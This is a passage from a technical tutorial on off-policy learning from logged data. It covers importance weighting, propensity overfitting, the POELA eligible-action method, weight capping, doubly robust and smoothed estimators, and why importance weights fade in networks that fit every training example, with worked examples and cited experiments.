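The regret of the resulting policy is at most $2/\sqrt{\tau}$ times the root-mean-square error of the predictions on the logging distribution. With two equally likely actions and an error of 0.1, this bound is about 0.28. The bound grows with the prediction error, so a small model that cannot represent the rewards may do better by optimizing the policy's value directly.

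### When a baseline helps

Subtracting a baseline, as BanditNet does, can make the policy objective stable. With a baseline of 1.5, the two rewards in the coin-flip example become −0.5 and 0.5, so the network chooses action 2 whichever way the coin fell. In general, the policy objective is stable if the adjusted reward is positive for the best action and negative for the rest.

In classification, any baseline between the rewards for wrong and right answers meets this condition, which helps to explain BanditNet's success on CIFAR-10.

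Suppose the reward is 1 or 2 for half the visitors, depending on the action, and 3 or 4 for the other half. A baseline of 1.5 separates the actions only for the low-reward visitors, and a baseline of 3.5 only for the high-reward ones. A baseline of 2.5 doesn't separate them for either group. A baseline that varies with the context could separate the actions for every visitor, but finding one is usually about as hard as predicting the rewards.

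### Experiments with neural networks

In a 2020 draft, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. They gave right answers a reward of 2 and wrong answers a reward of 1, so the regret equals the share of wrong answers. They used two logs, one from the hand-written policy used to test BanditNet and one from a policy that chose uniformly among the ten classes.

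| Training method | Wrong answers, hand-written logging policy | Wrong answers, uniform logging policy |
|---|---|---|
| IPS, no baseline | 84.6% | 79.2% |
| IPS, tuned baseline | 9.5% | 27.1% |
| Regression on rewards | 8.0% | 14.3% |

The same network trained on full labels was wrong 5.8% of the time. The baseline made a large difference, but regression did better on both logs, especially the uniform one. That fits the theory, although the uniform log is also harder because only about a tenth of its records show the right class.

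Another experiment used World3, a simulator whose rewards vary continuously, with 1,000 training records. Even with the best constant baseline, the policy trained on the weighted score had several times the regret of the value-based policy.

The final version of the paper tests stability more directly, using simulated rewards and two actions. It redraws the logged actions 20 times while keeping the contexts and rewards fixed. The unstable policy objective again had a large bandit error. On CIFAR-10, the network first improved and then overfitted, so stopping training early could help somewhat by preventing it from fitting every record.

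Bandit error can also be negative. Suppose a logging policy picks the best action 95% of the time, but outcomes are so noisy that the action with the highest observed reward is truly best only 70% of the time. A network that copies the log then picks the best action more often than one that fits the full feedback. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider this a useful feature of their split because it shows when the logged actions contain more information than the rewards. They also warn that regression may lose its advantage if some actions have zero propensity, if the log omits something that influenced both the action and the outcome, or if actions are continuous.

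### Dropping the cases that went badly

Self-normalization also fails in the example with low-paying and high-paying visitors. A network that fits every record can put all its weight on the records with a reward of 4 by choosing the unlogged action on every other record. Its self-normalized score is 4, although no policy can earn more than 3 on average. The low-paying visitors have no weight in the estimate, and the network chooses the wrong action for half of them.

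Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022) study this form of propensity overfitting in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*. A policy can choose a patient's treatment but not which patients arrive. In the self-normalized estimate, however, a patient's share of the total weight depends on whether the policy's choice matches the recorded treatment. A policy can therefore score well by choosing treatments other than the ones recorded for patients who did badly.

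In one example, half the contexts have one action that gives a reward of 1, and the other actions give 0. In the remaining contexts, half the actions give −1 and the rest give −5. The best policy gets 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its true value is 0. The log has fewer records than there are actions, and only one record has a positive reward. A learner can choose the recorded action in that record's context and an unrecorded action in every other logged context. That record then has all the weight, so the estimated value is 1.

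The policy's true value is much lower. If it picks at random among many unrecorded actions, it earns about −3 in the unfavourable contexts and close to 0 in the favourable ones, or about −1.5 overall. Where the log shows a reward of −1, the policy abandons the best available action.

Avoidance becomes easier when each case involves several decisions. The weight of a sequence of decisions is the product of the ratios at each step, so one disagreement with the log can remove the entire sequence from the estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a risky operation that either succeeds immediately or leads to a long series of further procedures and a bad outcome. If those procedures involve 19 yes-or-no decisions, there are more than 500,000 possible sequences, and no realistic log contains them all. A policy can choose the operation and then follow an unrecorded sequence, so that only the immediate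 successes count.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar failure in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. Because the records included almost no untreated patients, the algorithm had little evidence about how they would fare, and it rated minimal treatment above treatments with known poor outcomes. This can happen without importance weights, and it shows why the guarantee for regression requires every action to have a positive propensity.

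### Why the usual safeguards fail

Validation data may not expose the problem, because the same doctors produced both the training and validation data. Suppose one patient in five is very sick, doctors treat these patients aggressively 999 times in 1,000, and the learned policy withholds the treatment from them. Among 3,000 held-out patients, about 600 are very sick, and there is a 55% chance that all of them received aggressive treatment. In that case, they all have a weight of zero, and the self-normalized estimate reflects only the healthier patients. A plain IPS estimate on held-out data is still right on average, but only because the data occasionally include a very sick patient who was not treated aggressively and has a weight of 1,000.

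Shifting the rewards so that none is negative removes the incentive under plain IPS, but it doesn't change how a self-normalized estimate ranks the policies. Adding 5 to every reward in the unfavourable example would give the avoiding policy a self-normalized score of 6, while the best true value would be 5. Doubly robust estimators add a reward model and often subtract its predictions from the rewards, which can leave the same incentive in place.

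Another option is to allow only actions that the logging policy takes with some minimum probability. But when each patient's state is nearly unique, the log usually contains only one action per state, while several others may pass the threshold. The learner can still avoid a recorded action that had a bad outcome by choosing one of the others. When researchers have to estimate the propensities, a model that overestimates the probability of a rare treatment can let that treatment pass the threshold too, which makes bad outcomes in the log easier to avoid.

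Penalizing the variance of the estimate does not reliably help either, because avoiding a small group of patients may barely change the variance or the effective sample size and still make the estimate much too optimistic.

### Restricting the policy to eligible actions

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to allow an action only if the log contains it in a similar state. For a state $x$ and a chosen distance $\delta$, the eligible actions are

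$$A(x)=\{a:\text{ the log contains }(x',a)\text{ with }\operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le\delta\}.$$

After each training step, the POELA algorithm (policy optimization with eligible actions) sets the probability of every ineligible action to zero and rescales the rest. Its objective is still a self-normalized estimate with capped weights and a variance penalty.

If the policy changes smoothly, the restriction prevents the total weight in a neighbourhood from vanishing. An importance weight is at least the new policy's probability of the logged action, because that probability is divided by a propensity of at most 1. If probabilities change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, they differ by at most $L\delta$ between a state and its neighbours. Each eligible action has at least one record nearby, so the weights sum to at least $1-\delta L|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions.

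This guarantee is weak. With 25 actions, it is uninformative unless $L\delta$ is below 0.04. Since weights should average 1, a neighbourhood with 100 records should have a total weight of about 100, but the guaranteed minimum is no more than 1. The guarantee also covers only single decisions, so the weight of a long trajectory can still shrink to almost zero.

The method needs a sensible measure of similarity, and Liu and colleagues used ordinary Euclidean distance between patients' measurements. Gottesman and colleagues give a reason for caution about such choices. They grouped patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy from the clusters. When they repeated this with different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments.

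POELA still assumes that the log records everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. It also excludes any treatment that nobody tried on a similar patient, even if that treatment would work better. This drawback is greatest with small datasets, because the set of eligible actions expands as the log grows, to include every action the logging policy might take.

### Results for tumours and sepsis

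Liu and colleagues first used a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours, where they could measure a policy's true value. Each month for 30 months, the policy decides whether to give chemotherapy. It receives a reward for shrinking the tumour and a penalty for using the drug. The logging policy followed a fixed nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

The standard simulator is non-Markov, meaning that the policy lacks some of the information needed to predict what happens next. A modified version supplies it. In the table, 0 is the value of random treatment and 100 is the value of the best policy trained directly in the simulator. PO-CRM extends Norm-POEM to neural networks and sequences of decisions. BCQ and PQL are value-based methods that avoid actions that are rare in the data.

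| Method | Non-Markov, true value | Non-Markov, overestimate | Markov, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| POELA | 95.9 | −1.3 | 89.5 |
| PO-CRM (variance penalty) | 77.3 | 15.7 | 63.3 |
| Minimum logging probability | 77.0 | 16.1 | 69.2 |
| BCQ | 13.6 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| PQL | 19.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 |

The non-Markov averages come from five runs, and PO-CRM's has a standard error of 14.6, so PO-CRM could trail POELA by much less or much more than 18.6 points. POELA also beat PO-CRM in the Markov version and when the researchers estimated the propensities. POELA's advantage over value-based methods is less consistent. PQL beat POELA in the Markov version, and BCQ's non-Markov score rose from 13.6 to 57.8 when the researchers kept the best-scoring version from each training run instead of the last.

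The sepsis experiment used the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients, with a choice among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors every four hours for up to 20 steps. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and 0 otherwise, so estimated values can be read as survival percentages. On 2,995 test patients, POELA had an estimated value of 92.3 and an effective sample size of 437, compared with 86.9 and 289 for PO-CRM. The actual survival rate under the doctors' treatment was 81.1%.

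The training weights suggest that avoidance occurred. PO-CRM gave 0.3% of its total weight to patients who died, which implies an estimated survival rate of 99.7% on the training records. POELA gave them 2.8%. A good policy should give these patients less weight than the doctors' policy does, because it would prevent some deaths, but a drop from about 19% to 0.3% is hard to believe.

These results depended on how the researchers selected policies. They required an effective sample size of at least 200 on validation data. Without that rule, PO-CRM's effective sample size on the test data fell to 21, and PQL's estimated survival rate of 96.3% was based on the equivalent of 1.3 patients. POELA lost its advantage when the researchers used a neural network to estimate the doctors' propensities and kept the best-scoring version from training. Its estimated value was then 85.0 with an effective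 sample size of 228, compared with 85.5 and an effective sample size of 355 for PO-CRM. No simulator was available to check the sepsis estimates, which use the same kind of self-normalized score that the learners had optimized.

### Choosing between policies with long trajectories

Cases can drop out of an estimate even when nobody trains a policy on the log. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) call a selection method unfair if it picks a worse policy more often than the best one. They compare policies fixed in advance, using a log of random choices between two actions.

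In one example, moving left always gives a reward of 1 and returns the player to the start. Moving right gives nothing until the player reaches the end of a chain of ten states, where each further move right gives a reward of 10. One policy moves left 99% of the time and the other moves right 99% of the time. Over 200 steps, the right-moving policy earns more than eight times as much. The two policies have the same distribution of weights, so neither is closer to the logged behavior. Yet with 1,000 trajectories, plain IPS ranked the left-moving policy higher about 60% of the time, and the self-normalized estimate did so about 95% of the time. Random moves seldom reach the end of the chain, so the large rewards rarely appeared in the log.

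In another example, half the trajectories have two steps and half have 80. One policy does well on the short trajectories and the other on the long ones, with typical total rewards of 1.39 and 39.52. The median self-normalized estimates were 1.98 and 0.02, which ranks the policies in the wrong order. A long trajectory's weight is a product of 80 ratios and is almost always close to zero, so the estimates reflected only the short trajectories. Doroudi and colleagues point out that this error could favour a bad teaching program or chatbot that makes people leave early.

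Gottesman and colleagues could not tell from sepsis records which of four policies was best. They compared a learned policy, the doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. If a policy always picks one treatment per state, a patient's record gets a nonzero weight only if the doctors made the same choice at every step, which happens in few records. Estimates with unnormalized weights varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of values. The learned policy looked better than the doctors' decisions with an estimator that combined normalized weights and a reward model, but not with normalized weights alone.

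Researchers still use these estimates to evaluate medical policies. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis treatment with self-normalized weights after limiting the ratio at each step to 10. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) uses the records of 44,894 patients to examine a policy for stroke treatment. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, which is below the 10% that the paper treats as the minimum for a reliable estimate.

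## Capping weights and adding a reward model

When a few weights are as large as those in the stroke study, a handful of records can determine the whole estimate. Capping prevents this by replacing every importance weight above a limit $M$ with $M$. The capped estimate of a policy's value is

$$\hat V_M(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\min(w_i,M).$$

It has a lower variance than plain IPS, but it is biased.

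### The bias of a capped estimate

A capped weight equals the original weight minus any excess over $M$. The original weights give the true value on average, so the bias comes entirely from the excess:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat V_M(\pi)\big]-V(\pi)=-\,\mathbb E\big[r\,\max(w-M,\,0)\big].$$

If rewards are never negative, the estimate is too low on average by the expected product of the reward and the excess weight. Only actions that the new policy takes more than $M$ times as often as the logging policy contribute to this shortfall.

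On the site that showed ad B once in 1,000 visits, each record of B has a weight of 800. Capping weights at 100 lowers B's average contribution from 4 percentage points to 0.5, so the estimates average 1.1% instead of 4.6%. But with 10,000 visits, each click on B adds one point to the estimate instead of eight, and the root-mean-square error falls from about 5.7 points to 3.6. Almost all of the remaining error is bias.

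This bias makes unfamiliar policies look worse than they are when the data records rewards, which is the safer error, but better than they are when it records positive losses. Suppose the site records a loss of 1 for every visit without a click. The new policy's true risk is 95.4%, but with the same cap the estimates average 28.9%, as if 71% of visitors would click.

For this reason, Swaminathan and Joachims subtract the largest possible loss from every loss and divide by the range, so that all losses lie between −1 and 0. With capped weights, a fixed policy's estimated risk is then never below its true risk on average.

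### Training on a capped score

When a record's weight exceeds the cap, its contribution no longer depends on the policy, so its gradient is zero. With non-negative rewards, this removes the incentive to keep raising the probability of a logged action. But if losses are positive and a network starts with a weight above the cap on a harmful action, that record does nothing to lower the action's probability. Caps on token-level weights in language-model training can remove gradients in the same way.

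Capping does not stop a learner from copying the log. In the toy example, the right action has a loss of −2 and all others have −1. With 100 actions and a log in which no input repeats, the copying function scores −100 or lower without a cap, while the best function scores −2 on average. A cap of 10 changes these scores to −10 or lower and −0.2. Every nonzero weight is 100 before capping, so the cap divides both scores by ten and leaves their order unchanged.

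The cap even makes copying easier. A policy that gives each logged action a probability of only 10% already has a weight of 10 on every record, so it gets the full score whatever it does the other 90% of the time.

Scaling the losses to between −1 and 0 makes the two functions tie in this example, because copying a wrong action no longer improves the training objective. If some wrong actions had a loss strictly between −1 and 0, the copying function would regain its advantage.

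### How to choose the cap

*Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008) recommends a cap of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ records. With weights capped at $M$, the variance of the estimate is at most $M\,\mathbb E_\pi[r^2]/n$, so it goes to zero if $M$ grows more slowly than $n$. The bias goes to zero if $M$ grows without limit. A cap of $\sqrt n$ meets both conditions, even when the uncapped estimate has infinite variance.

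In the ad example, this rule gives the cap of 100. A cap of about 270 would have lowered the error slightly, from 3.6 points to 3.3, but finding it requires knowing the true click rates. Ionides also gives a rule that picks the cap with the lowest error as estimated from the sample. In his tests, it performed about as well as $\sqrt n$. Caps that grew as $n^{1/4}$ eventually caused too much bias, and caps that grew as $n^{3/4}$ reduced the variance too little.

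His analysis concerns a fixed target distribution. If a learner can copy the log, a higher cap also raises the score it can reach by copying. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (Liang, Jiang and Fu, 2025) proposes new limits for simulations and for machine learning on historical data.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, 2012) set the weight to zero for records whose weights exceed the limit. They call this clipping, but it is a form of masking. They set the limit at the fifth-largest weight in the log, though they note that in theory it should be chosen before seeing the data.

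Masking discards more information than capping, but its bias has a simple bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value exceeds the expected masked estimate by at most 1 minus the expected remaining weight. In the ad example, masking removes B and leaves an expected weight of 0.2, so the true click rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 80.6%. The site could narrow that range by showing B more often or raising the limit, but not by collecting more visits under the same logging policy and limit.

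Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing by randomizing the thresholds that ads had to meet for a prominent position. They used 22 million result pages to estimate the effect of lowering the thresholds by 18%, and the estimates closely matched the results of a separate trial. The confidence intervals widened sharply for thresholds outside the range the researchers had explored.

For training, they maximize the masked estimate because it is a lower bound on the value. Maximizing favours candidates with lucky scores, so they use confidence intervals that hold for every candidate at once, which is practical when the class of candidates is small. In their ad auctions, they tuned two numbers for each group of search queries.

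Swaminathan and Joachims set the cap to the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the logged propensities. They caution against setting it much lower, because if every weight reaches the cap, all policies get the same score.

### Counterfactual risk minimization

A capped score does not show how reliable it is. As Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, point out, even with a large log a fixed policy's capped risk is above its estimate about half the time. Two policies can also have the same score but very different variances. Counterfactual risk minimization, the principle behind POEM, therefore adds a penalty:

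$$\min_\pi\;\hat R_M(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the capped terms $\delta_i\min(w_i,M)$.

The penalty comes from an upper bound on the true risk. With losses between −1 and 0, each capped term lies between $-M$ and 0. An empirical Bernstein bound limits how far the average of such terms is likely to be from its expected value, using the variance observed in the data. To cover all policies at once, Swaminathan and Joachims add a cost based on the covering number $N$, the smallest number of policies that can closely approximate the whole class on any $2n$ records. Because capping negative losses can only raise the expected risk, the result also bounds the true risk. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, every policy in the class satisfies

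$$R(\pi)\le\hat R_M(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat\sigma^2(\pi)\,Q}{n}}+\frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1},\qquad Q=\ln\frac{10N}{\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so training can omit it. POEM replaces the constants in the middle term with $\lambda$, chosen on validation data.

Like the guarantee for small classes of policies, this bound becomes uninformative when a network can choose between two actions separately for each record. The bound's last term alone then exceeds $20M$ unless the losses are tiny, although the true risk is between −1 and 0.

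The penalty can also fail to discourage copying at all. In the toy example with the original losses, if none of the logged actions is right, every capped term of the copying function is −10. Their variance is zero, so the function with the most misleading score gets no penalty.

The penalty helped with linear models. Swaminathan and Joachims compared training with and without it, using capped weights in both cases. On the TMC dataset, the penalty reduced the expected number of wrong answers per example from 2.808 to 2.197. The gains on the other three datasets were smaller, between 0.3% and about 3%, but statistically significant over ten runs.

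Faury and colleagues show that, for small penalties, the penalized score equals the worst average loss over slightly reweighted versions of the log, where chi-square divergence measures the change. These versions contain only recorded cases, so even the worst one cannot include an action missing from the log. Their own method instead uses KL divergence, which gives high-loss records exponentially more weight. It outperformed existing methods on four datasets.

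### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to reduce the influence of large weights is to predict most of the reward and use the weights only to correct the predictions. The doubly robust estimator starts with a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$, which predicts the reward of each action in each context. For every recorded context, it averages the predictions over the new policy's actions. It then adds the difference between the observed and predicted reward for the logged action, multiplied by the importance weight:

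$$\hat V_{DR}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The weighted differences average to the true value minus the predicted one, so the correction cancels the model's error. This requires the same conditions as IPS, and the reward model must also be independent of the records in the sum. If the reward model is exactly right, the differences average to zero even when the propensities are wrong, which explains the name "doubly robust".

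The estimator can still have high variance. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, point out that even a perfect reward model cannot predict random outcomes, and large weights multiply the difference between predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose the site's reward model correctly predicts a 3% click rate for ad A but predicts 4% for ad B, whose true rate is 5%. The table gives the resulting errors, in percentage points, for a log of 10,000 visits and a true value of 4.6%.

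| Estimator | Average estimate | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 4.6 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| IPS, cap of 100 | 1.1 | −3.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Reward model alone | 3.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Doubly robust | 4.6 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Doubly robust, cap of 100 | 3.9 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Without a cap, the reward model barely helps, because a click is hard to predict and still gets a weight of about 800. With a cap, the bias depends on the reward model's error instead of the whole reward, so it shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.7. The reward model alone does slightly better than the two combined, but about ten showings of B are too few to establish that its error is so small.

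With non-negative rewards, capping alone gives conservative estimates, but adding a reward model removes this protection. If the model had overestimated B, the cap would have limited the correction and left the estimate too high. A learner could then raise its estimated reward by choosing actions that are rare in the log and whose rewards the model overestimates.

### Cross-fitting

A flexible reward model can cancel the correction. If it fits every reward in its training data exactly, and the estimator uses the same data, every difference $r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)$ is zero, so only the predictions are left, whatever the weights are. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that doubly robust learning is then identical to regression on rewards.

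Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each record's reward with a model that wasn't trained on that record. For example, an analyst can divide the log into five parts, train a reward model on four of them and compute the differences on the fifth. Repeating this for each part uses every record, and the differences still reflect the model's errors, so the estimate is again unbiased for a fixed policy.

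Adding a reward model does not protect a flexible policy from fitting chance outcomes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions that the logging policy chooses equally often. Action 1 always gives 0, while action 2 gives 1 or −2 with equal probability, an average of −0.5. Suppose the reward model predicts these averages exactly. When the log shows action 2 with a reward of 1, the reward exceeds the prediction by 1.5 and the weight is 2, so action 2 scores −0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.5, while action 1 scores 0. A network that fits every record therefore chooses the worse action on about a quarter of them. Regression with the same reward model would always choose action 1.

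### Smoother weights

Capping treats a weight just above the limit the same as one a thousand times larger. Smoother methods reduce large weights gradually. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace each weighted reward $wr$ with

$$\frac1\lambda\ln(1+\lambda wr).$$

For small values this is close to $wr$, and for large ones it grows logarithmically. It behaves like a soft cap at $1/\lambda$, but its gradient never reaches zero for a positive reward. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, a click on ad B counts 220 times, compared with 100 under the cap and 800 under plain IPS. The estimates average 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Their root-mean-square error is 3.3 points, slightly better than the cap's 3.6.

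Sakhi and colleagues derived the formula from an upper bound on risk that applies to many ways of shrinking weights. When the bound uses only the first two moments of the data (the average and the average square), the best choice is to cap the product of weight and reward. When it uses all moments, plain IPS terms are best, and substituting them into the bound gives the logarithmic formula. For rewards between 0 and 1, the estimate is on average too low by at most $\lambda S$, and its variance is at most $S/n$, where $S=\mathbb E[(wr)^2/(1+\lambda wr)]$. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the variance but generally adds bias.

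Two related methods change the propensity. Implicit exploration adds a constant to it, and exponential smoothing raises it to a power below 1. With a constant of 0.005, a click on B counts 133 times, and with a power of one half it counts 25 times. Sakhi and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as implicit exploration's bound at the matching setting.

The advantage was small in practice. On one dataset with 16,384 records, the logarithmic bound was 3.5% away from the true risk, compared with 4.1% for implicit exploration, 4.9% for the paper's own bound with capping and 13.8% for the older kind of bound behind POEM. Choosing among four policies by plain or self-normalized IPS sometimes gave one worse than the logging policy, which never happened with the upper bounds. In 200 learning tests, the logarithmic method achieved 36.8% of the possible improvement over the logging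 policy, about the same as implicit exploration.

Those policies were also simple and linear, and the learning method penalized their distance from the logging policy. Without such a penalty, smoothing does not prevent copying. In the toy example with 100 actions and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the copying function scores about −24 or lower, while the best function averages about −0.3.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari et al., 2024) adjusts the largest weights using a curve fitted to the upper end of the weight distribution. The curve's shape indicates whether the estimate is probably reliable. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the logarithmic method to data that arrive in batches. It also points out that part of the original error bound stays above zero even when the logging policy is optimal, and changes the objective to speed up convergence.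 *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) analyses exponential smoothing and other adjustments within one framework.

### Tests on real advertising logs

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) released logs of more than 103 million banner ads from Criteo. Criteo's system had chosen the products in each banner partly at random and recorded the propensities. For banners with six products, the largest inverse propensity was 2.3 × 10¹⁵. On these banners, a policy that ranked products at random had an average weight of 0.506 ± 0.066 (99% confidence interval), far below the correct value of 1.

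The researchers therefore compared learning methods only on banners with one product, where the largest inverse propensity was about 536,000. All the methods trained linear models. The table shows IPS estimates on held-out data, with approximate 99% intervals.

| Policy | Clicks per 10,000 ads |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 ± 2.1 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 |
| Regression on rewards | 48.4 ± 3.3 |
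| IPS | 54.1 ± 2.5 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 ± 14.0 |
| POEM (capping and variance penalty) | 58.0 ± 3.4 |

Only POEM was clearly better than the logging policy, although its interval overlaps with that of IPS. The doubly robust policy's interval is too wide to tell whether it was an improvement. Regression worked well with large networks on CIFAR-10, but here it did worse than the logging policy. This may be because a linear model is too simple to predict clicks accurately.

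## Importance weights in networks that fit every training example

Capping limits the influence of large importance weights. In a network that fits every training example, the weights may have hardly any influence to limit. This failure occurs in ordinary supervised learning, where every example has a complete label and a fixed positive weight $w_i$ that the network cannot change. The weighted training loss is

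$$\hat L(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$ of a model with parameters $\theta$.

When losses cannot be negative, a model with zero loss on every training example minimizes the weighted loss for any positive weights. Any other minimizer must also have zero loss on every example, so all positive weights give the same set of minimizers.

Importance weights matter when a model can reduce its error on one example only by increasing its error on another. If a model must predict a single number for two examples with true values 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.5 gives the lowest squared loss. Giving the second example nine times the weight moves the best prediction to 0.9. A model that can make a separate prediction for each example can fit both values exactly, with or without the weights.

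### Which perfect fit training reaches

Many models can fit the same training data perfectly and still disagree on new cases. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that importance weights do not affect which perfect fit training reaches in linear models with squared loss and linearly independent inputs. Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only how much of each input is added. Steps of this kind can reach only one perfect fit from a given starting point.

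Classification is different because the usual logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, never reaches zero. The margin $m$ is the model's score multiplied by the example's label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the model is right. If the data are separable, meaning that some model gets every example right, training can always lower the loss by making the parameters larger. For linear models, gradient descent then tends toward the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

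*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights do not change this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as listing it three times, and extra copies do not move the boundary that is farthest from the nearest examples.

Take a spam filter that counts the words "prize" and "meeting". Its training data are one spam message containing "prize" once and one ordinary message containing "meeting" once. The filter's score is $a$ times the number of prizes minus $b$ times the number of meetings, and a positive score means spam. The two margins are $a$ and $b$. Give the spam message a weight of 100 and the other a weight of 1, and use the loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the logistic loss for large margins. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, gradient descent gives

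$$a=\ln(1+100t),\qquad b=\ln(1+t),$$

where $t$ is the step size times the number of steps. The difference between $a$ and $b$ never exceeds $\ln 100$, about 4.6, but both grow without limit. Their ratio therefore approaches 1, which is its value at every step of unweighted training.

A new message with one "prize" and two "meetings" counts as spam while $a$ is more than twice $b$. At $t=1$, $a$ is 4.6 and $b$ is 0.7, so the weighted filter marks it as spam. After $t=98$, the weighted filter classifies the message as ordinary, as the unweighted filter does. For a message with 10 prizes and 11 meetings, however, the two filters give different answers until $t$ is about $10^{20}$, which is far beyond any real training run.

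Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that this slow convergence occurs generally in linear models on separable data. The distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times $1/\log t$, and the weights affect only that constant.

### How the effect fades during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in practical networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. The relative class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and training lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

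Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs the network labelled as dogs, but by the end they had no clear effect. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among nine networks for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a photograph's label. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time. Voting removes some random variation, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but changing the weights evidently made little difference.

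The weights' effect took a long time to disappear when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually train it on such tasks for three or four. Early stopping, or ending training before the network fully fits the data, can therefore preserve much of the weights' effect.

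L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, also preserves some of the importance weights' effect. In the spam example, adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss stops $a$ and $b$ from growing without limit. With $\lambda=0.1$ their final ratio is 3.0, so the message with one prize and two meetings is still classified as spam. With $\lambda=0.001$ the ratio is 1.8 and the message is classified as ordinary. The strength of the penalty determines how much the importance weights count, and Byrd and Lipton object that they provide no basis for choosing that strength.

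Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalize large parameters, did not preserve the effect of the importance weights. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in a residual network, though the reasons are unclear.

Classifying cats and dogs is a mild test, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on how common cats are. Byrd and Lipton therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

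### Minority groups in large models

When importance weights lose their effect, the harm is greater if a shortcut works for most of the data. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied two such cases. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender, and blond men are rare. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers weighted each example by the inverse of its group's frequency, so that every group counted equally, and measured the highest error rate in any group.

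On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Larger networks fitted every training example and had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the data never got below 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose that, of 1,000 bird photographs, 50 have an unexpected background and 100 show a bird whose appearance is misleading. A network that relies on the background has to memorize 50 exceptions, while one that relies on the bird has to memorize 100. Giving the 50 exceptions more weight doesn't change either number.

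Removing data does change them. If the researchers keep all 50 exceptions and only 50 of the other photographs, relying on the background still requires memorizing 50 examples, but relying on the bird requires memorizing only about 10. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% average error of the small network trained with weights on all the data. Removing an example gives it a weight of zero, and the proof covers only positive weights.

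### Can a different loss restore the effect?

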